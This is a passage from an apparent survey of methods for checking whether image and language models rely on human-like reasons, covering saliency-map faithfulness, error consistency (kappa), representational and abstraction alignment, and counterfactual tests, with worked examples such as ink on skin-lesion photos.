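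A worst-case theorem may matter little for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran an experiment with ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict how the output would respond when a feature moved by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

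These image experiments changed one pixel at a time, but an alignment score concerns whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, though real networks may behave better on regions. In the bird experiment by Zhou and colleagues, SHAP marked the altered regions better than chance, but still poorly. SHAP compares an input with a baseline, so it may suit large changes better than small ones. An auditor with an exact question can often answer it without a saliency map by querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs.

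### Where the model looked and what it used there

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only which part of an image a model relies on. In a study of 195 image classifiers, Bang and colleagues found some with high alignment scores but low accuracy. They suggest that one possible reason is a spurious correlation inside the object. If all the apples in the training images are red, a model can learn to recognise apples by colour alone. Its saliency would fall on the apple and its IoU could be close to 1, but it might fail to recognise a green apple.

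This limitation also affected their digit experiment, where they put the coloured square in the corner so that a saliency map could show whether a network relied on the colour or the digit. If they had coloured the digits themselves, networks that used the colour and networks that used the shape could both have scored well.

High scores are therefore weaker evidence than low ones. If the map is reliable, a low score shows that the model used something outside the marked region, which is a reason to investigate. A high score rules out shortcuts in the background, but the model may still rely on shortcuts within the object, such as colour or texture. In the apple example, a test set with green apples would reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to include them.

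### The score depends on the instrument

The 195 classifiers, all built for ImageNet, ranged from 1 million to 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. Bang and colleagues scored all of them with Vanilla Gradients. They also scored the 150 that contain convolutional layers with Grad-CAM, which needs such layers. (A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, while an image transformer cuts it into square patches and relates the patches to one another.)

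The models' IoU scores were between 0 and 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.2 would be among the best with the first method and among the weaker ones with the second. The choice of models and the cut-offs also differed and may explain some of this gap, but neither has anything to do with how well a particular model reasons.

Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues don't conclude that transformers reason worse, because they consider the scores not directly comparable. With Vanilla Gradients, a transformer's map often highlights rectangular blocks because the network reads the image in patches. These blocks fit the reference region differently from the smoother maps of convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues recommend saliency methods designed for transformers.

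The comparison rule mattered much less. Ranking the models by IoU or by the Pointing Game gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.902, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement may reflect the gap between transformers and convolutional networks, if that gap appears in both scores. Still, a developer can probably rank models with either rule if the maps all come from one suitable method.

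Bang and colleagues also tested whether models with higher alignment scores adapt better to new tasks, as they expected of models that use human-like reasons. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal descriptions of images, using one example per class from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. The alignment scores did not correlate with the results. CIFAR-100 pictures typically show a single object, so the test may have been too easy to reward good reasons. We can also learn little from it about medical images with ink in them. Still, it leaves the scores without evidence that they predict how well a model generalises.

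The choice of saliency method has an even larger effect on results for newer models that answer questions in writing. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) compared saliency maps for Qwen2.5-VL with heat maps made by people for the same questions. An earlier study of such models had reported a rank correlation of −0.20 with the human maps and concluded that the models attend to very different places than people do. Shen's method, which combines attention weights and gradients from all the model's layers, gave +0.25.

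The two studies used different models and perhaps different questions, so comparing results within Shen's own experiment is more informative. On the same model and images, six saliency methods gave correlations from −0.153 to 0.250. Removing the extra weight that Shen's method puts on deeper layers changed its correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. A researcher could therefore find that this model's attention correlates positively or negatively with people's, depending on one setting.

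Choosing the saliency method that agrees best with people would be circular, because it would assume what the score is supposed to measure. Shen therefore also tested faithfulness by measuring how far the model's confidence in its answer fell when the patches each map ranked highest were deleted, and how far it recovered when the same patches were restored to a blurred image. Shen's method beat the other saliency methods on this test, but the human heat maps did slightly better still at every setting. The model evidently relied on the areas that people had marked, so the modest correlation of 0.25 may reflect flaws in the saliency maps as much as differences between the model and people.

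### A mismatch can be harmless

Even when a faithful map differs from the human one, the model may have a good reason. Shen gives two examples in which the correlation was negative but the answer was right. One question asked what type of tennis court a photograph shows, and the model answered clay. People concentrated on the player, while the model's saliency was on the orange surface and the lines, which are surely better evidence. The other question was whether some people in a boat were going forward or backward. People focused on the body of the boat, while the model used the oars and the splash.

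An alignment score would penalise the model in both cases. Other mismatches in the same paper did coincide with mistakes. The model called a men's restroom unisex, and the map showed that it had given weight to the sinks but not the urinal. It also named a ceiling lamp as the light source in a room lit by the sun, with almost no saliency on the window. Unlike the score, a person who looks at the map and the answer together can usually tell these mismatches from the harmless ones.

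Shen picked these examples by hand, so they show that harmless mismatches happen but not how often they happen. The human maps also record where people looked, which is not always what they would give as the reason. Someone asked to mark the evidence for a clay court would probably have marked the ground. A better reference would remove some of these mismatches, although people can disagree about the reference too.

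### Can better maps repair the scores?

Several recent papers try to fix saliency maps rather than abandon them. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) attributes much of the confusion to a lack of clarity about which question a map is meant to answer. A map for "Why husky?" should differ from a map for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", because fur texture may separate the two breeds without explaining why the animal is a dog. Most methods answer only "Why this class?". The paper adapts existing methods to answer the other kinds of question and introduces four tests of whether the answers are faithful.

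The test for "Why B and not A?" blacks out the pixels that a map marks as favouring B, in steps from the top 10% to the top 90%. If the map is right, the model's output should shift from B towards A. Across four networks and three image collections, a method that combines information from several layers of the network did best. On ImageNet photographs and a standard convolutional network, it scored 25.1, while Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. The maps did much better at explaining broad groups, such as cars, than at explaining what distinguishes one kind of car from all the others, but each test uses its own formula, so the size of that gap is only suggestive.

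Question-specific maps would make alignment scores more precise, but they need question-specific references. A box around a dog is a reasonable reference for "Why dog?" but too coarse for "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", where someone would have to mark the features that distinguish the breeds.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) address the apple problem in *ConEx*. They observe that ordinary maps show where a model attends but not what it perceives there. In their method, a language model lists visual attributes for each class, and an image-segmentation tool finds them in photographs. For each attribute, such as "yellow beak", the method averages the network's internal activations over about 100 image segments that show it and over 100 that show other attributes. The difference between the two averages is a direction inside the network that represents the attribute. The method can then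 mark where the network detects the attribute in a new image, and estimate its importance by masking that area and measuring how far the probability of the class falls. The resulting map for a class such as "hornbill" labels the parts by name.

These maps also did well on tests of faithfulness. With a standard convolutional network on ImageNet, deleting the pixels they highlighted reduced the network's confidence faster than deleting those highlighted by any of eight ordinary saliency methods. In a study with 58 people, participants saw an image with one highlighted concept and had to pick the matching explanation from five. They chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 58% and 34% for two older concept-based methods. So far, the full maps work only for convolutional networks, because transformers don't preserve locations in the same way.

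The list of attributes is a weakness for measuring alignment. The method keeps only attributes that occur often enough and together cover the object well, so it is unlikely to include ink beside a mole or a ruler in the corner. The researchers consider it an advantage that their maps leave out spurious correlations, but an auditor is looking for those correlations. A map built from the object's attributes will tend to highlight the object even if the model relied on something else. The labels may also be imprecise. If every yellow beak in the photographs is also curved, the direction that the method calls "yellow beak" could partly represent the curve.

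Other work uses human judgements to improve maps. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of saliency-based and concept-based explanations, and built an automatic score that predicts which explanations people will prefer. They propose using it to develop explanations that people find easier to interpret. The score measures plausibility, which is valuable in itself, but a developer who used it to select maps could favour plausible maps over faithful ones and so make the alignment scores worse.

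## Do the model's mistakes and categories resemble people's?

Researchers who distrust saliency maps can instead compare a model's behaviour with people's. A model that decides on roughly the same grounds as people should make mistakes on the same images and group the same things together. When it is unsure, it should be choosing between things that people also consider similar. Researchers measure these resemblances with error consistency, representational alignment and abstraction alignment. None of these measures requires people to mark regions of an image, but each requires people's answers to the same test, their judgements of similarity, or an agreed hierarchy of concepts.

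### Shared mistakes

Two observers who each get 80% of a test right may fail on the same items or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency* to tell these cases apart. Both observers, say a person and a network, classify the same images, and the researchers note only whether each answer was right. The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Accurate observers often agree by luck alone, so the researchers calculate how often two observers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ would agree if their mistakes were unrelated:

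$$c_{exp} = p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, then expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A kappa of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

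Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images and agree on 80, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Both are right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, and each misses another 10 that the other gets right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about 4 images.

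*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of items on which one might as well have copied the other's result. In the example, the second observer copies 37.5 of 100 results. The two agree by chance on 68% of the remaining 62.5, which adds 42.5 agreements for a total of 80.

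Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment, in which ten people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both about 96% accurate, which left few mistakes to compare. Most of the test pictures were therefore line drawings, black silhouettes, or pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

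On the pictures with mismatched texture, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. The kappa with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its developers had modelled on the brain and called the best current model of the primate visual pathway. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored slightly higher than both, at 0.080. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other, so they made much the same mistakes. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

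A kappa near zero is fairly strong evidence that two systems work differently, because systems that decide in the same way should fail on the same items. Random lapses of attention weaken this evidence a little, since even a perfect copy of someone's strategy would not repeat them. But people have such lapses too, and they still agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the networks.

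Comparing a model's mistakes with people's, like measuring accuracy, can miss a shortcut that works on most of the test images. If most melanomas and few moles in a test set are marked with ink, a skin classifier that relies on the ink will usually give the same answers as dermatologists. The test set needs enough images in which the ink is misleading, such as inked moles, to reveal mistakes that dermatologists wouldn't make.

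### Unequal accuracy and noise

Kappa only partly corrects for accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 95 of 100 images and a model on 60, and the model fails on all 5 images that the person misses. They agree on 65 images and would be expected to agree on 59 by chance, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.41, or about 0.15. No model with 60% accuracy could have a higher kappa with this person. An observer who makes no mistakes has a kappa of 0 with everyone less accurate. Klein and colleagues show that the comparisons between people and models in an influential study of 52 vision models often involved quite different accuracies. Comparisons between two people usually involved more similar accuracies, so their kappas would tend to be higher for this reason alone.

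The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated observers whose true kappa was 0.5 and found that even 400 images gave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the study of 52 models. When they recalculated that study's results on resampled data, people still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models could have been second best by error consistency.

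They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. The pictures with mismatched texture meet the image requirement, with 1,280 per observer. The line drawings and silhouettes have only 160 each per observer, so those results deserve less weight.

Newer models do better, though the figures are hard to compare because the test images differ. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar images for models trained on web-scale collections, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people and concludes that the two still behave quite differently.

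People also differ from one another, so how well a model matches people may depend on whom it is compared with. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which studies how vision models group shapes, reports an average kappa of 0.489 across the 45 pairs of ten observers, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Each person's average kappa with the other nine varied less, from 0.313 to 0.616. An auditor who compares a model with a single dermatologist could therefore get a result that is misleadingly high or low, and a panel would be a better reference.

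### Shared categories

Error consistency needs mistakes. *Representational alignment* can be measured even where neither side makes any, because it is the similarity between how a model and people organise the same items internally. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, found that studies of it in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning share five components, each of which the researchers choose:

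- the data, such as a set of photographs
- the two systems, such as a group of people and a network
- the measurements, such as people's judgements and the network's internal activations
- the embedding, which turns each set of measurements into a form that allows comparison
- the alignment function, which gives the score

The same framework divides studies into those that measure alignment, those that try to increase it, and those that map both systems into a common space.

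Researchers often compare a model's categories with people's using a *similarity matrix*, a table whose cells give how alike each pair of items is. A network represents an image as a long list of numbers, $x_i$, and researchers often take the product $S_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$ as the similarity of images $i$ and $j$. Researchers can't read such a list from a person's mind, so psychologists use the *odd-one-out* task, in which they show people three pictures and ask which one doesn't belong. Someone who picks the cake from a tapir, a sheep and a cake has treated the tapir and the sheep as the most similar pair. Over many trials, the share in which people pair two items estimates how similar they find them.

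The usual alignment function is a rank correlation between the two matrices. The invented numbers below describe four items, and therefore six pairs.

| Pair | Similarity for people | Rank | Similarity for the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard, dog | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Lizard, fern | 0.30 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Dog, fern | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Dog, truck | 0.15 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Lizard, truck | 0.10 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
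| Fern, truck | 0.05 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

The ranks differ by 1 for two pairs and by 0 for the rest. With $d$ for these differences and $n = 6$ pairs, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{210} \approx 0.94$$

A high correlation between a model's similarity matrix and people's can hide the one confusion that matters. For example, when asked to remove the odd one out from pictures of a lizard, a dog and a fern, people remove the fern, but the model might remove the dog. This is a good reason to look at odd-one-out choices as well.

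The score also depends on which layer the researchers measure. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks always matched people best in their final layer, whereas transformers trained on pairs of images and text matched best in their middle layers. Measuring only the final layer would therefore underestimate how well those transformers match people.

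### From dog breeds to living things

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that a standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. They suspected that models generally learn which dog breeds resemble each other but fail to learn that dogs and fish are both animals. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of picking the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as the background colour.

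To test the suspicion, the researchers collected a dataset of odd-one-out judgements called Levels from 473 participants, according to the paper's preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from a single category, and some tested where the boundary between categories lies. The researchers scored each model by how often it chose the same picture as most participants. Guessing would score 33%. For comparison, they calculated how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

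| Type of triplet | Models before training on human judgements | Models after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things from one category | 46.0% to 57.7%, and one at 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 82.0% to 93.7% for classifiers and image-text models, 70.4% for a captioning model | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

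Many of the models were good at category boundaries, but the worst hardly beat guessing when comparing broadly different things. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then-current multimodal language models, roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision models. After training, the models agreed with the majority on broadly different things more often than individual participants did, which is possible because individual choices are noisy. On things from the same category, the models still agreed with the majority less often than individual participants did.

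The THINGS dataset, collected by psychologists, contains millions of human odd-one-out judgements but covers only a few thousand images. Lampinen and Greff explain that a large model trained directly on this dataset overfits and loses much of what it had learned. The researchers therefore built a "teacher" by keeping a strong vision model fixed and training only a small addition to it on THINGS. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on test triplets, where noise in the human data limits any model to about 66.7%. It then made odd-one-out judgements on a million other images, and the researchers trained further models to reproduce these judgements, including the teacher's uncertainty about each one.

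After training, the models also tended to be more uncertain where people took longer to respond. On broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

Representational alignment has some supporting evidence that saliency-based scores lack. In Bang and colleagues' study of ImageNet classifiers, higher saliency-based scores were not associated with better learning from one example per class. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models towards human similarity judgements, learning from one example improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every model also became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. None of these tests involves odd-one-out choices, so the gains can't come from practising that task.

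Closer alignment with human judgements doesn't always improve a model's performance. The survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues cites a study in which models with very high or very low alignment learned better from few examples than models in between. Object-recognition models with higher accuracy have also often had lower alignment. Low alignment therefore doesn't show that a model will perform badly. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgements vary between individuals and cultures and contain contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

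### What the model hesitates between

In specialised subjects, people have often written down their categories, as in medical classifications, so researchers don't have to infer them from thousands of choices. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's uncertainty with a written hierarchy of human concepts. They assume that a model confuses concepts it represents as similar. If it has learned human categories, it should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

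The hierarchy is an *abstraction graph*, which links specific concepts to more general ones, such as oak to tree to plant. For each input, the method assigns the model's probability for each possible answer to the matching concept. It then adds the probabilities up the graph, so that "tree" gets the total for oak, maple, pine and every other tree. Boggust and colleagues call the result the *fitted abstraction graph* and define three metrics on it.

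*Abstraction match* measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears one level up. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_v v \log v$, where $v$ runs over the probabilities at one level. Entropy is 0 when all the probability sits on one concept, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For a set of inputs $D$,

$$M = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \big[ H_i(\text{specific level}) - H_i(\text{general level}) \big]$$

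Boggust and colleagues start with three images on which a classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20. The table shows similar cases, with entropy in bits.

| The model's probabilities | Entropy among classes | One level up | Entropy one level up | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak 60%, maple 20%, pine 20% | 1.37 | Trees 100% | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark 60%, whale 20%, dolphin 20% | 1.37 | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 0.97 | 0.40 |
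| Elephant 60%, mushroom 20%, bicycle 20% | 1.37 | Three unrelated groups, 60%, 20% and 20% | 1.37 | 0 |

A model may recognize a tree but be uncertain about its species. In another case, it may be unable to tell what kind of thing is in the picture, or it may have learned a connection that people would not make. Its top answer might be right in both cases, so accuracy would treat them alike.

*Concept co-confusion* finds pairs of concepts that a model often hesitates between. For concepts $k$ and $l$ with values $v_{ik}$ and $v_{il}$ on input $i$,

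$$C(k,l) = \frac{\sum_i H([v_{ik}, v_{il}])}{\sum_i H([0.5, 0.5])}$$

An input with values of 0.4 and 0.6 contributes 0.97 to the top sum, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.47. The formula gives odd results when the two values don't add up to 1. For example, a concept at 0.6 next to one at 0 still contributes 0.44, although the model is not confusing the two. A high score is therefore a reason to look at the individual inputs.

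*Subgraph preference* is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one part of the graph, such as the general answers, exceeds the highest value in another, such as the specific answers.

### Pictures, professions and medical codes

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to a small network that classified CIFAR-100 images with 67.7% accuracy. The dataset sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups. In nearly half of its decisions, the network was confident in a single class or group, and these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts, and these included half of its mistakes. Most of its errors were therefore not harmless confusions between similar classes. It did best on people. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of its uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people".

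Some low scores come from flaws in the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in every group, which leaves two vehicle groups with no meaningful difference between them. It also separates sharks from whales, a biological distinction that is hardly visible in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels. The right response depends on what the classifier is for, so the score alone can't determine it. A developer who only wants to sort pictures by appearance might prefer to change the hierarchy, while a zoologist might want better pictures.

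The second case study tested five older language models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) on S-TEST, in which models complete sentences about places and people's occupations. S-TEST compares one specific answer with one general answer, such as "Alberta" and "Canada". Boggust and colleagues replaced these pairs with WordNet, a large hierarchy of English words, which gave them more than 1,500 concepts related to occupations. For one musician, a model's top answer was "photographer" when the right answer was "composer". An ordinary test would count this as an error, but all of the model's probability was on kinds of artist.

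On the original test, BERT-large preferred the specific answer for 42% of the sentences about locations. When the researchers compared the specific answer and everything below it with everything above it, the figure rose to 97%. They conclude that the original test underestimated the models' preference for specific answers. However, group size may explain some of the increase, because the metric takes the highest value in each group and a larger group has more chances to contain a high value. The same problem affects their finding that models often prefer a wrong occupation to a correct one at any level of detail, since there are far more wrong occupations than correct ones.

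Three language-model researchers tried the tool and noticed things they had not been looking for. One found that a model often confused lawyers with painters. Another saw that the model gave some probability to "professional" in all 4,994 sentences about occupations, perhaps because the word often appears in other senses in the training text.

The third study applied the method to human decisions in MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records in which medical coders have labelled patients' notes with codes for diseases and procedures. Developers use it to train models that assign the codes automatically. Boggust and colleagues built fitted graphs from the labels on 3,372 notes, using the official classification, ICD-9, as the hierarchy. Four coding experts examined the results and found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on these records might do badly in a maternity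 clinic. They also found many codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, which good coders try to avoid by asking the doctor for details. A model could therefore agree very closely with these labels and still not code as the profession intends. The method revealed this problem with the labels, which most other metrics would treat as correct.

The evidence that the tool is useful comes from 30- to 60-minute interviews with these seven experts. The interviews show that specialists can use it to find real problems. The researchers did not compare it with other methods, so we don't know whether specialists would find more problems with it than with a simple list of common errors.

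### Similar behaviour, different reasons

All of these metrics are used to infer something about a model's reasons from how closely its behaviour or categories resemble people's. Geirhos and colleagues say of their own measure that similar errors are a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which follow different steps but always produce the same sorted list. Different behaviour is therefore much better evidence of different reasons than similar behaviour is of shared ones.

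A model and people can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that, when one compares a model with a panel of people, kappa is a rescaled covariance between whether the model gets each item right and the share of people who do. It therefore measures whether the model and the people tend to get the same items wrong. For example, a network that relied on the colour of the surrounding skin and a dermatologist who studied the border might both misjudge a blurred photograph of a mole, and each such image would raise their kappa.

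Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, directly tested whether similar categories imply similar reasons. They used 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects and derived 20 million choices of the same kind from VGG-16, an older image classifier. The human and model similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55. They then fitted numerical dimensions that predicted each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network judged whether it was about meaning, such as "food-related", or about appearance, such as "round" or "green".

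Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while the network's were more often about appearance or a mixture of both. Some dimensions seemed to match but differed on closer inspection. For example, one that stood for animals in people also gave high values to cages and mesh in the network. The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and the network had chosen the same picture based on different dimensions.

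The dimensions are statistical summaries of the choices, so they may not correspond to steps inside the network or in anyone's head. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, did so to a smaller degree, so the difference may shrink in newer models. Relying on appearance is sometimes desirable, for example when a model judges moles by colour and shape.

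Abstraction alignment has a further weakness because it uses the model's confidence to infer how its concepts are organised. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a model is confidently correct, since there is no uncertainty to analyse. Developers can also change a model's confidence without changing its concepts, by adjusting a setting called temperature after training. Halving the temperature turns the 60/20/20 split over trees into about 82/9/9 and lowers the abstraction match from 1.37 to 0.87. Their interface reports the share of uncertainty that disappears, which stays at 100% in this example but would fall from 29% to 21% for the shark.

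A model may confuse the same categories that people do, but for the wrong reason. Suppose a skin classifier often confuses melanoma with other skin cancers and rarely with harmless moles, as a dermatologist might. It may have learned what cancers have in common, or it may have learned to recognize the ink that surgeons put next to lesions they plan to remove. Both models would have the same fitted graphs, but removing the ink and checking whether the answers change would tell them apart.

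## Does the model's answer depend on the reasons people intended?

In a *counterfactual test*, someone changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should, for example by removing the ink from a photograph and classifying it again. This directly measures whether the answer depends on that feature, whereas saliency maps estimate what mattered to a model, and similar mistakes only suggest similar reasons.

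### Two rates and a score

A complete test changes both kinds of feature. The answer should change with an intended feature, such as the border of a lesion, and stay the same when only an irrelevant one changes, such as the ink beside it. Neither check is enough alone. A model that calls every lesion harmless ignores ink perfectly, and a model that answers erratically will often respond to a changed border. One simple score therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

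$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{answers that changed as they should}}{\text{edits to intended features}} - \frac{\text{answers that changed}}{\text{edits to irrelevant features}}$$

Suppose a hospital edits 100 photographs of melanomas so that ragged, multicoloured lesions become smooth and even, which should change a model's answer to "harmless". It also adds ink to 100 photographs of moles, which should not change the answer. The table shows invented results for four models.

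| Model | Answers changed by editing the lesion | Answers changed by adding ink | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges mostly by the lesion | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Judges mostly by ink | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −0.50 |
| Always answers "harmless" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Answers erratically | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |

Reporting both rates along with the score is safer. A model with rates of 90% and 40% scores 0.5, and so does a model with rates of 50% and 0%, but ink affects only the first.

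In the ink study, ink added 41 false alarms among 107 moles, so it must have changed the network's verdict on at least 38% of them. The researchers did not alter the moles themselves, so we can't tell from their data how strongly the network responded to borders or colours.

Counting changed answers misses some effects. If ink raises the model's predicted probability of melanoma from 55% to 95%, the answer stays the same. Testers can compare probabilities instead, but then they have to decide how large a change matters.

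### Querying the model repeatedly

Comparing two versions of a photograph can also miss a dependence that appears only between them, for example if a network reacts to faint ink but not to dark ink. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reliably reveal such dependence. They recommend defining the question exactly, then querying the model as many times as needed to answer it.

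To test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, the tester chooses the feature, the range $\delta$ over which to vary it, and the smallest change in output, $\varepsilon$, that counts. The test should clear a model whose output doesn't change anywhere in that range and flag one whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. It tries $n$ random values of the feature and flags the model if the output changes at any of them. A model whose output doesn't change is never flagged, so the specificity is 1.

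The sensitivity depends on how narrow the model's reaction can be. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output can't change faster than some rate $L$ as the feature changes. A bump that rises to $\varepsilon$ and falls back must then be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so each random query has a chance of about $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing on it. This gives

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

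In their example, $L$ is 1, and the question is whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. A single query has a 0.02/0.05 = 40% chance of finding the bump, and five queries find it 92% of the time. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a query has to land on the right value of all ten at once, so its chance falls to about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% then takes roughly 20,000 queries. By the same arithmetic, 20 pixels would take about 200 million.

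These figures are for a test that has to work on every possible model. The researchers note that the test may be very inefficient for models with more structure. Faster methods exist, but it is unclear which questions they are guaranteed to work for. An auditor would also need a value for $L$, which is hard to establish for a large network.

Most practical questions take far fewer queries. Finding out whether real ink changes the model's answer about a photograph takes two. Even in their own experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues needed only 20 altered copies of each example per feature to establish the ground truth for judging the saliency methods.

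### Do people's explanations predict which words matter?

For a counterfactual test, someone has to specify which features should matter. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, took this information from explanations that people had already written and called their measure *importance alignment*.

The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from a dataset whose annotators tried to write sentences that would fool a model. When annotators succeeded, they explained why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

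Prasad and colleagues used each explanation to score every word of the input. Their simplest method gave a 1 to words that also appeared in the explanation, ignoring common words such as "the", and a 0 to the rest. For 60 examples, three of the researchers also marked the words they believed the annotator had considered important. The researchers correlated these scores with the size of each word's Integrated Gradients attribution in the model, then subtracted the correlation obtained with an explanation written for a different example. This removes agreement unrelated to the example, such as when a model always gives weight to certain words.

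On the 60 examples the researchers marked, BERT-base, a small language model with 48% accuracy on the dataset, had the highest score of the eight models, at 0.39. ELECTRA-large was the most accurate model, at 58%, but scored only 0.20. The three small models of this type averaged 0.34, and their larger versions averaged 0.23. Smaller models didn't always score higher, since one that ignored word order scored 0.04. With that model excluded, none of the alignment scores on these examples correlated with accuracy. They also didn't predict how well a model did on a separate test designed to catch crude shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words.

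The study asks the right question, but its evidence is weak in three ways.

- The researchers estimated the effect of each word with Integrated Gradients instead of changing the words. They also discarded the signs of the attributions, which were the part that depended most on the model in the 2018 randomisation tests.
- Because annotators had explained only the cases that fooled a model, the researchers scored each model only on examples that it got wrong. A high score there could mean that the model weighed the right words and still drew the wrong conclusion, or that it fell for the trap the annotator had described.
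- The automatic word scores correlated with the researchers' own markings at only 0.24 and 0.14, so "what people expected" depended a lot on how the researchers extracted it.

Prasad and colleagues considered asking people which word, if blanked out, would change the model's prediction most, but thought this too difficult for most non-experts. They also note that another measure of word importance could replace Integrated Gradients. Blanking out each word and recording how the answer changes would make importance alignment a counterfactual test.

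### Testing for concepts inside the network

Some intended reasons are hard to edit in an input. For example, making a lesion less asymmetrical without also changing its size or border is difficult. Concept-based tests instead look for the concept inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these tests, TCAV, which was one of the explanations in the user study by Adebayo and colleagues.

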